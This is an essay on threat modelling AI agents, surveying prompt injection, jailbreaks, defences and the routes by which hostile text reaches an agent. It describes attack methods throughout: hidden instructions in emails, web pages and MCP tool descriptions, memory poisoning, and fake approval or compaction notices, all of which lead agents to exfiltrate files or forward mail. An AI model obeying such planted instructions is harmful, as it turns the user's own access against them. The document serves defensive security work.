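# Threat modelling for AI agents when language and tool access are the attack surface

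## Threat models, attack surfaces and AI agents

A threat model is a structured description of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what its makers do about those threats. Security engineers write threat models for websites, phone apps and company networks, preferably before these are built, because design flaws are easiest to fix then. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions such as sending mail or running a command. It acts with its owner's authority, but much of the text it reads comes from people its owner doesn't know. Threat modelling is awkward to apply to agents because nobody can yet reliably keep commands and data apart in a language model, as programmers can in ordinary software.

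### Four questions

Threat modelling has many methods, and Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft, thought anyone who insists on a single one mistaken. Most current practice does share a skeleton of four questions, whose wording Adam Shostack, one of that article's authors, worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. "What are we working on?" The team settles which system, or which part of one, it is examining.
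2. "What can go wrong?" Here it collects the threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat gets a response, even if the response is to live with it.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team looks back over its work and judges it.

In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) advises against the wording "What are we building?" because it brings in everything the team has already built and reopens old decisions. For the third question, he says a team can mitigate a risk by adding a control, eliminate it, transfer it to somebody else, or accept it. One of his examples amounts to elimination. A sign-up form collects photographs of identity cards that nobody uses again, and protecting the photographs costs more than they are worth, so the team drops them.

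Practitioners differ slightly on how to word the fourth question. The version in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack agrees that this wording helps beginners but finds "good enough" hard to assess, and Hernan and colleagues had already acknowledged that there was no well-established measure of a threat model's quality.

A written threat model can be short. *Threat modeling in practice*, from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guidance, lists five parts: a description of the system, a list of assumptions, the threats, an action for each threat, and a way to verify that the actions worked. The list of assumptions is easy to skip, but it is the part of an existing threat model that an agent is most likely to invalidate.

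The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines a threat as a potential event that could do harm, a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, and an attack as the exploitation of a vulnerability to make a threat real. Under this definition, a vulnerability does not have to be a mistake in code.

### An ordinary web application

OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an older, archived guide, uses a college library's website as its worked example. Students and staff can log in and search for books. Staff can also request books, and librarians can add books and create users. A web server handles the pages and stores its records in a database, which it reaches over a private network.

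Modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram to show what they are working on. Hernan and colleagues use four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). On the library's diagram, the students, staff and librarians are interactors, the web server is a process, and the database is a data store. Arrows between them show the flows of log-in details, searches and results. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, a place where data passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. One boundary is between the public internet and the web server, and another is in front of the database, where some accounts may only read and others may also write.

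Microsoft's engineers used a checklist of six categories, whose initials spell STRIDE, to identify what can go wrong. Each category violates one property the system should have. The table applies the categories to the library and adds the usual countermeasures from Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2017).

| Category | Property it breaks | On the library website | Usual countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
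| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with another student's password | Passwords, multi-factor log-in, digital signatures |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters catalogue records in the database | Permissions, digital signatures |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A staff member requests a book and denies it, and no log exists | Secure logging and auditing, digital signatures |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A student reads personal data meant for librarians | Encryption, permissions |
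| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests makes the site unusable | Permissions, filtering, quotas |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A student gains a librarian's power to create users | Permissions, input validation |

The categories that apply depend on the type of element. According to Hernan and colleagues, data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; interactors face spoofing and repudiation; and processes face all six threats. The modeller works through the diagram one element at a time and writes down the threats that apply. Shostack reports that 80 to 90 per cent of the issues organisations find through threat modelling are reasonably straightforward to fix.

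SQL injection, which OWASP's guide places at the library's log-in page, is one of those. The page takes a username from a stranger, and the web server puts it into an SQL command for the database. If the code inserts the name directly into the text of the command, an attacker can type characters that end the name and begin a new command, which the database runs with the web server's rights. The fault is in that line of code, and a parameterised query fixes it by passing the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

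The log-in page is part of the library's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term similarly in its glossary entry *attack surface*, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Neither definition mentions faults, so the log-in page would belong to the attack surface even if its code were perfect. A list of known faults is narrower, since it covers only the places where the surface is known to be flawed.

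### The parts of an agent

Suppose the library now gives its librarians an AI assistant. The assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and puts out text. The developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must never do, such as disclose a reader's borrowing record. The model receives the system prompt in its context window, the single sequence of text that also holds the user's request and everything the agent has read so far. The agent's tools are functions it can call to search the librarian's mail, look up titles in the catalogue or send a message. Memory carries notes forward between steps and, in some systems, between sessions.

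An ordinary program, the orchestrator, ties these together. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

A librarian types a harmless request for an AI agent to answer yesterday's message from a lecturer about a book for her course, after checking whether the library holds it.

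1. The orchestrator assembles the context window from the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the librarian's request, and passes it to the model.
2. The model puts out a tool call, a search for the lecturer's message. The orchestrator runs the search with the librarian's own access to the mailbox and adds the message to the context window.
3. The context window now contains the book's title, and the model puts out a catalogue search. The result (two copies, one on loan) goes into the context window as well.
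4. The model puts out a call to the mail tool with a short reply. The orchestrator sends it under the librarian's name.
5. The model puts out a sentence telling the librarian that the answer has gone. It contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

Nothing went wrong, but at the second step, words from someone other than the librarian or the developer entered the same sequence of text as the library's instructions.

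Dehghantanha draws a trust boundary where outside content such as web pages, uploaded documents and email enters the context, and tells designers to treat that content as hostile. He draws a second boundary between the model's output and anything that executes it. From the standpoint of classical security, he argues, the model is an "untrusted code generator", and another component must check its output before anything runs. The library's web server is also a process on a diagram, but its programmers decided in advance how it would handle each kind of input, whereas how the model handles an email depends on the email's wording.

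Long before there were AI agents, Hernan and colleagues warned that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. For example, a threat model for a mailbox could reasonably assume that a person would read each message and decide what, if anything, to do about it. That assumption fails when the mailbox is connected to an agent, even though the mail software hasn't changed.

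### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model writes text that overrides the deployer's instructions. For example, if the library opened its assistant to the public, a student could write a message that makes the assistant break its rule on borrowing records.

In an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. Its user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has planted text in one project's introductory file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The assistant opens the file while doing its task and may add the instruction to its plan. Dehghantanha blames the design decisions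 to trust retrieved text and to let the tool run unchecked. The attacker never interacts with the assistant and need not know who uses it. The user is the victim of this attack, rather than the attacker as in a direct injection.

A jailbreak instead targets the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests from anyone. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. Someone who gets forbidden material out of a model outside such an application has therefore jailbroken it without prompt injection. Prompt injection can also happen without a jailbreak. For example, a hidden line that asks the library's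 assistant to forward a message to a new address need not involve any subject that safety training covers.

Not all writers separate the terms this clearly. Dehghantanha counts jailbreaks as a form of direct injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, say that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection or its goal, and that prompt injection also covers data theft and the misuse of tools. They also point out that a jailbreak that produces only offensive text in a chatbot can become a command to read, write or send in an agent with tools. Willison's narrower usage is more helpful for a threat model, because training a model to refuse dangerous subjects does not protect against a polite request to forward a file.

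### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well such attacks work as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on what they count. Suppose one attacker writes ten different texts and a tester runs each of them ten times against an agent. One text works in five of its ten runs and the other nine never work. The success rate is 5 per cent if the tester counts runs (5 of 100), 10 per cent if the tester counts texts that worked at least once (1 of 10), and 100 per cent if the tester counts attackers who succeeded at least once (1 of 1).

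Researchers also need to specify what counts as a successful attack, because an agent that sends a harmful message has failed more seriously than one that only drafts it. A success rate covers only the attacks that researchers tried, and it doesn't measure how often real attackers will attempt them.

### Early history

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was supposed to translate a text and instead followed an instruction inside it. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building applications by appending a user's words to their own prompt. That same week, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon made it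 post nonsense and threats. Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which would separate instructions from data, but in an April 2023 update he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture language models then used. In those early cases, the attacker typed directly into the application and it replied with text. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues examined indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive through untrusted external content, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cite their paper for this form of attack.

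### The claim about the attack surface

An attacker may be able to get readers' personal data from the library's assistant just by sending the library an email, whereas getting it from the website requires a fault in the code, a stolen password or a careless librarian. A complete list of the known faults in the mail software, the catalogue and the orchestrator would not include the email route, because each program would be working as intended.

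A list of software faults never described everything an attacker could use, as the stolen password shows. Agents also have plenty of conventional faults. Dehghantanha reports a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution, which lets an attacker run a program on someone else's machine, across 11 of the software frameworks that connect models to tools. He calls the result a hybrid attack surface, which combines failures of the model with the older failures of software and its suppliers. The claim at issue is therefore that a list of software faults leaves out attacks that may now need only text that the agent will read.

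## Why a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data

An agent's orchestrator can identify the source of every piece of text. In the library's assistant, the developer wrote the system prompt, the librarian typed the request, and the mail tool returned the email. It is hard to pass this information to the model in a form that always governs its behavior.

### One sequence of tokens

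The assistant turns these sources into an action in six steps:

1. The orchestrator keeps a list of messages and labels each one with a role, such as system, user or tool.
2. A template, which is ordinary code, joins the messages into one long text and puts markers around each to show its role.
3. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The role markers are usually reserved tokens, and well-written software stops outside text from producing them.
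4. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. The word "send" gets the same vector in the system prompt as in a stranger's email.
5. A mechanism called attention updates the vector at each position, layer after layer, with a weighted sum of information from the other positions it can draw on, whatever their source.
6. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A call to the mail tool is just a run of tokens produced this way.

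*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) writes the fifth step as the sum of one part from trusted positions and one from untrusted positions. The model's decision to call a tool or refuse depends on the single vector that contains both parts.

### Role markers as learned conventions

Role markers began as a formatting trick. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an early model might reply to an arithmetic problem with another arithmetic problem, because it was continuing the text. Users therefore typed labels for a user and an assistant, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers that software inserts, and added more roles as they needed them.

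Nothing in the model's arithmetic prevents text after a tool marker from acting as an instruction. The marker affects the model's behaviour only because training has taught the model to respond to it. Developers do some of this training deliberately, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training on ordinary chat logs has the same effect, since the replies in them nearly always obey the system prompt. The model applies what it learned to any text the marker encloses, so an orchestrator that mislabels a web page as a user message gives the page's author a user's influence.

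Ye and colleagues tested how far models rely on the markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only what the markers changed. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool marker. In all four models they examined, the way the messages were written outweighed the marker. The probe still classed them as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and the probability of tool output never passed 20 per cent.

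This confusion also predicted hijacking. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions claimed that the user had written it. The agent obeyed in 2 per cent of trials in the group where the probe scored the command as least user-like, and in 70 per cent in the group where the probe scored it as most user-like. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

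### The comparison with SQL injection

The faulty log-in page on the library's website might build its SQL command with this line of code:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types an ordinary name, the database receives a command with that name between two quotation marks. The second mark shows where the name ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark of his own ends the name early, and the database treats whatever he types next as part of the command. The repaired version is:

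```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The database takes the structure of the command from the first argument, where the question mark marks the place for the name supplied in the second. It therefore treats an attacker's fragment of SQL as a name, which matches nobody, and the query returns nothing.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of fault to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, so a caller could fake the signal and phone for free. The eventual fix was to give control signals a separate channel, which is also what the parameterised query does.

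The assistant's code might build a prompt in much the same way as the faulty query:

```
prompt = "Answer this message for the librarian: " + email
```

Model providers' interfaces accept the instruction and the email as separate messages labelled by role, but the template then joins them into one sequence, and the model computes its answer from all of it. English also lacks a grammar like SQL's that determines which characters are commands. "Please send the list to the new address" could be an order to the assistant or a sentence for it to summarise, depending on the context. The assistant can't ignore every request in the email either, because the librarian has asked it to answer one.

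The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar cure. A database treats instructions and data differently by design, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

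He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that holds authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the harm when it does. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

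His description of the mechanism is right, but trained models do distinguish between roles to some extent. When Ye and colleagues left a conversation's markers in place, their probe cleanly separated the model's reasoning from the user's words. However, an attacker can imitate the features that this distinction depends on.

### Structured queries

StruQ is the closest thing to a parameterised query for a language model. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a front end puts reserved tokens between them and removes anything in the data that could be mistaken for one of those tokens. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on examples, about half of which had a second instruction planted in the data. In those examples, the correct answer never followed the planted instruction.

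The defence was tested on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, by planting an order to print a particular word. The best handwritten attacks worked 96 per cent of the time without the defence, but none worked more than 2 per cent of the time with it, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Attacks optimised by computer for each case did much better. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. With the defence, it still succeeded in 58 per cent of cases on Llama and 56 per cent on Mistral, down from 97 and 99 per cent.

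The front end can use code to ensure that no reserved token gets into the data. Whether the model then ignores an instruction in the data depends on its training, whereas a database needs no such training.

### Preference training

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought StruQ's training left something out. It raised the probability of the right answer without directly lowering the probability of the answer the attacker wanted, and a model has so many possible outputs that the first does little to ensure the second. SecAlign shows the model both. Each example contains an input with a planted instruction, a wanted answer to the real instruction and an unwanted answer to the planted one. Training then minimises this quantity:

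```
loss = −log σ( β × (G_wanted − G_unwanted) )
```

Here G is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as G for the wanted answer rises relative to G for the unwanted one. The algorithm, direct preference optimisation, is a standard way to train models on human preferences, but SecAlign needs no human judges because the wanted answer is always the one that responds to the real instruction.

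The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8 per cent on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27 and 45 per cent under StruQ. Each test was again a single exchange in which the attacker tried to make the model print a word.

In a larger test with agents, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign's training recipe made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model much worse at legitimate work. The recipe always put the false instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned nothing.

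The new recipe puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, the model completed 84.5 per cent of ordinary tasks when trained with the varied positions and 15.5 per cent when trained without them. Attacks succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time against the model trained with varied positions, compared with 14.7 per cent against the undefended model. No attacks succeeded against the model trained without varied positions, but this is little evidence of an effective defence because that model completed so few tasks.

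StruQ and SecAlign may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) examines both methods and reports that attacks designed around the model's architecture broke defences based on fine-tuning.

### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign use two levels, instruction and data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, proposes more levels. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and recommends training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI currently ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and tool output.

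*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, states the rule exactly. Each source's instructions define a set of acceptable answers. The model starts with the highest-ranked source and narrows the set with each source in turn, skipping any instruction that would leave no acceptable answer. Taken literally, this rule would have the library's assistant follow a hidden instruction to send an extra copy of its reply, because the instruction doesn't conflict with anything the librarian said. The model would skip it only if a higher source had forbidden such copies. A model that ranks instructions therefore still has to learn separately not to follow instructions in tool output.

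Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while a second model kept revising its attacks against the latest version. A short program graded every answer, so the model could not win by persuading a judge. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, share resisted | 44% | 100% |
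| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, share resisted | 88% | 91% |
| People revising their attacks, share of tasks broken | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| The same people, share of single attempts that worked | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The perfect score came from fixed attacks that could not be adapted to the retrained model. The human attackers could adapt, and they had a reason to persist because breaking a task usually earned them a share of a $510 bounty. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original. Their tasks were of the same kinds as those in the training set, so the results don't directly measure how easily an agent with tools can be hijacked. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack the retrained model after its training was finished, and the attacker's success rate started low but rose with further training. The retrained model kept its scores in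 science and mathematics, but its chat quality fell somewhat.

Work on the training data continues. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each one to produce the wanted and unwanted answers. Both change what the model learns, but the model still receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens.

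### Separate representations

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) changes the fourth of the six steps so that a token has one vector as an instruction and another as data. It splits a data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the model still needs ordinary fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors. The surrounding software determines which tokens are data, so an attacker cannot change a token's status by writing a false label in the text.

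One test of separation places an unrelated instruction either in the instruction part of a prompt, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where the model should ignore it. ASIDE, which rotates each data vector, raised scores on this test by 12 to 44 percentage points across models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, without any training on attacks. On one set of indirect injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, but on another it fell only from 45 to 36 per cent. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to each data vector instead of rotating it, made little difference in the same tests.

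These were small models, tested in single exchanges. After the first layer, the rotated vectors pass through the same attention as the other vectors, so the model starts with a clear signal about each token's role but still has to learn to act on it.

An agent that followed instructions only from the right source would still be vulnerable to some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt the arguments an agent passes to its tools even when the agent follows no outside instruction. If an email gives a false delivery address for a book, the library's assistant could send the book there while following only the librarian's instructions.

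### No guarantee and a low success rate

David C's position is that the weakness belongs to the design and developers can only contain it. Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, offer a proof of something similar. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The best possible observer is wrong with this probability:

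```
error = ½ × (1 − TV)
```

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce overlapping vectors and 0 if their vectors are distributed identically. At a TV of 0.98, the observer is wrong 1 per cent of the time. In an ordinary model, the vectors from the fourth step must overlap because instructions and emails use the same words. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that vectors in the deeper layers also overlap.

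They add that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can encode the same meaning in infinitely many ways. They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that encoding the same meaning differently will never change a decision about a tool. Their proof does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or designs in which a component outside the model authorises actions. It does not show how often attacks succeed, and they acknowledge that some defences work better than others.

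The case for training rests on how often attacks succeed. SecAlign suggests that models secure against prompt injection "may be possible", and Guo and colleagues found that their training carried over to attacks and tasks it had not included. A defence with no worst-case guarantee can still stop nearly every attack that people try, and familiar attacks do not usually succeed against several trained models.

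How much a low attack success rate can be trusted depends on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues argue that current models recognise familiar attacks but do not track who is speaking. In one of their tests, ordinary injections hijacked most of the OpenAI models 0 to 2 per cent of the time. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model. Those models date from 2025, and developers can train against this trick. But the gap shows that the success rate of known attacks is a poor predictor of the success rate of new ones. Attackers targeting GPT-5-Mini after its retraining still succeeded in more than a tenth of their tasks.

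This evidence suggests that training helps, but that it is safer to design systems on the assumption that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. How much failure is tolerable depends on the task. If an email with injected instructions triggers a pointless catalogue search once in a hundred times, that is a nuisance, but sending out readers' borrowing records at the same rate may be unacceptable. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

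## Where an attacker's text reaches an agent

A model's tendency to mistake data for instructions matters more when strangers can supply the data. A threat model for an agent therefore needs to list every route by which outside text enters the context window. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an indirect injection can come through an assistant's tools as well as its data, possibly without any user input.

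### An inventory of entry points

The table covers the library's assistant and some abilities it might gain later. A session's context window normally disappears when the session ends, so the last column shows whether an attacker's text can return in a later session.

| Entry point | Who can write there | How the text reaches the context window | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chat | The user, or every member of a group channel | As a user message | Gone, unless the agent keeps its history |
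| Email and calendar items | Anyone who knows the address | The mail or calendar tool returns it | Stays in the account and returns if the agent reads it again |
| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers, commenters | A search or browsing tool returns it | Stays on the site |
| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights, or anyone who can submit a file | A file tool or an upload | Stays in the folder |
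| Repository files and issues | Contributors to the files; often any account holder for issues | A coding agent opens them, and may load some instruction files automatically | Stays in the repository; instruction files load every time |
| Ordinary tool results | Whoever supplies the records behind the tool | As a tool message | Lasts as long as the record |
| Tool descriptions and installable skills | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account | The orchestrator loads descriptions at the start, and skills when a task needs them | Returns until someone removes the tool or skill |
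| Stored memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | The orchestrator adds saved notes | Returns until someone deletes the note |
| Screenshots | Whoever controls anything on the screen | As an image | The page or file remains |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, drawing on anything it has read | As a user message or tool result | Depends on both agents' memories |

An entry point deserves only as much trust as the least trusted person who can write to it. If publishers supply the book descriptions in the library's catalogue, a catalogue search returns text written by outsiders, even though the catalogue looks like an internal source. Another agent that reads publishers' websites and sends summaries to the library's assistant can also pass on a hostile instruction, with no sign of where it came from.

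A person and an agent can also open the same web page or email and read different text, because it may contain comments that browsers don't display or white letters on a white background. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney showed that this route works on one email summariser with no safeguards. The test came from Forcepoint, a company that sells protection, and gives little evidence about guarded systems. Hidden text also appears in job applications. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, puts the share of résumés containing it at about 1 per cent.

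An agent that works only from screenshots doesn't see text that never appears on the screen. However, it can read words inside a picture or an advertisement, and a filter that checks only the page's text would miss those words.

### Success rates by channel

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) compared several of these entry points on one agent, OpenClaw, which people can run on their own machines. They installed it on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They gave attackers five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or switching off the firewall, and counted an attack as successful only if the planted content affected the agent and the goal was achieved. They tested each of five models on the same 169 cases.

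| Channel | Cases per model | How the content arrived | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (three services) | 15 | User message | 100% (all models) | 100% (all models) |
| Email | 50 | Tool result | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Document on the server | 50 | Tool result | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Online tutorial | 50 | Tool result | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
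| Code repository | 4 | Code that the agent ran | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (four models) |

Overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these averages depend heavily on the mix of channels. Fifteen of the 18 attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.6 came through group chat. The rate would be much lower if a company connected the same model only to email, and much higher if it put the model in a busy public channel.

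Zhao and colleagues traced much of the group-chat problem to OpenClaw's ordinary code. It labelled emails and files as tool results, but it labelled every group member's message as a user message, the same label it gave the owner's requests. By default, anyone in the group could address the agent, and the attacks worked even from an account whose private messages OpenClaw would not accept. The model had no reliable way to tell the owner from a stranger, so a better model would not necessarily have helped.

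The channels also differed in how the attacks were presented and what the user asked the agent to do. The group-chat attacks were plain requests addressed to the agent, while the email, document and tutorial attacks used ten different disguises, such as a forged approval record. In the document case, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list to which the attacker had added an item. That request made obedience more natural, but it can't fully explain the result, because the user also asked the agent to follow the tutorial's steps, and four models never carried out the attack hidden there.

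The repository figures come from only four cases. In those, the hostile code ran when the agent imported a package, so the attack didn't need to persuade the model once the package was in use. This is an older kind of software attack, made possible here because the agent decided to install the package.

### Tool descriptions supplied over MCP

LivePI had no channel for hostile tool descriptions, which most older threat models also leave out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A description supplied over MCP reaches the model as follows:

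1. Someone connects the agent to an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools.
2. The orchestrator asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts.
3. The orchestrator passes this information to the model along with the system prompt and the user's request, so that the model can choose a tool.
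4. The model can draw on every description it has received, including those of tools it never calls.

Suppose the library connects its assistant to a free tool that formats citations. The publisher adds a sentence to the tool's description telling the assistant to copy all outgoing mail to a certain address. A librarian then asks the assistant to reply to a reader, without mentioning citations. The assistant may follow the publisher's instruction using the library's own mail tool. This can happen without the citation tool ever running, and even if its code has no flaws.

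In conventional software, a programmer reads a component's documentation while writing the program, and later edits to the documentation don't affect what the program does. An agent reads a tool's description while it is working, so later edits can change what the agent does. The description therefore belongs on the data-flow diagram as an input from the publisher, even if the publisher's code has passed a security review.

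Training a model to ignore malicious instructions is also harder when they appear in a tool description. Training can teach a model not to follow instructions in an email, but a tool description is supposed to guide the model's behaviour. A description might reasonably include "Check the reader's account before reserving a book", for example. The model has to judge whether an instruction goes beyond what a tool's publisher should decide.

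Reviewing a tool's description on the day of installation isn't enough, because the server can return a different one later. MCP includes a message for notifying clients that a server's list of tools has changed, which is useful when a publisher adds a feature. If the orchestrator accepts new descriptions automatically, the library has in effect approved whatever the publisher writes later without reviewing it.

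Installable skills raise the same problem more openly, because a skill's author is meant to instruct the agent. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain type of task. Zhao and colleagues included attacks written to look like a skill's rules, but delivered them through emails, documents and tutorials, so their results don't show what an installed skill could do. They cite other research in which hostile guidance reached OpenClaw through background files that users didn't see.

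### Memory poisoned once and recalled later

Long-term memory lets an attack begin in one session and take effect in another. In the library, this could happen as follows:

1. A stranger emails the library to say that requests for loans from other libraries now go to a new address.
2. The assistant reads the email during an unrelated task and saves the address as a useful fact.
3. The session ends, and a librarian deletes the email.
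4. A month later, another librarian asks the assistant to arrange such a loan. The orchestrator searches the memory for relevant notes and puts the false address into the context window.
5. The assistant sends the request, including the reader's details, to the stranger.

The second librarian's session contains no suspicious email, so anyone who examines only that session will have trouble finding the cause. The note may also look more trustworthy than the email it came from, because it is in the assistant's words and, unless the software records its source, nothing links it to the stranger. This email, like the one with the false delivery address for a book, didn't need to contain a command.

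Anyone whose text the assistant reads may influence what it writes to memory. People can miss this when they model memory as an internal data store, because only the assistant appears to write there.

Some agents also create a kind of memory within a session. When a long conversation no longer fits in the context window, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Hostile text that survives in the summary loses its original label. Attackers can also pretend that compaction has occurred. One disguise in LivePI was a fake notice that the user had approved an action before the earlier conversation was lost, with an instruction to carry on without asking again.

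Some companies plant text in assistants' memory for ordinary commercial reasons. Walsh reports that Microsoft found 31 companies doing this in February 2026. If the planted text describes a company as a reliable source, the assistant may recommend that company for months to a user who has forgotten the page the text came from.

### Signals created by the system prompt

A system prompt can include instructions about which features of a stranger's text the model should trust, even though strangers usually can't write in the prompt itself. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, studied this using phishing emails that contained no instructions aimed at an AI. The agent had to decide whether to proceed with an email's links or block them. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on the same 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

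The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many phishing emails the models let through. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, let through less than 1 per cent under one prompt and 97 per cent under another, which described an efficient executive assistant who avoids delays. Under a prompt that put security first, the models overall let through only 7 per cent of phishing emails but also blocked 57 per cent of legitimate ones.

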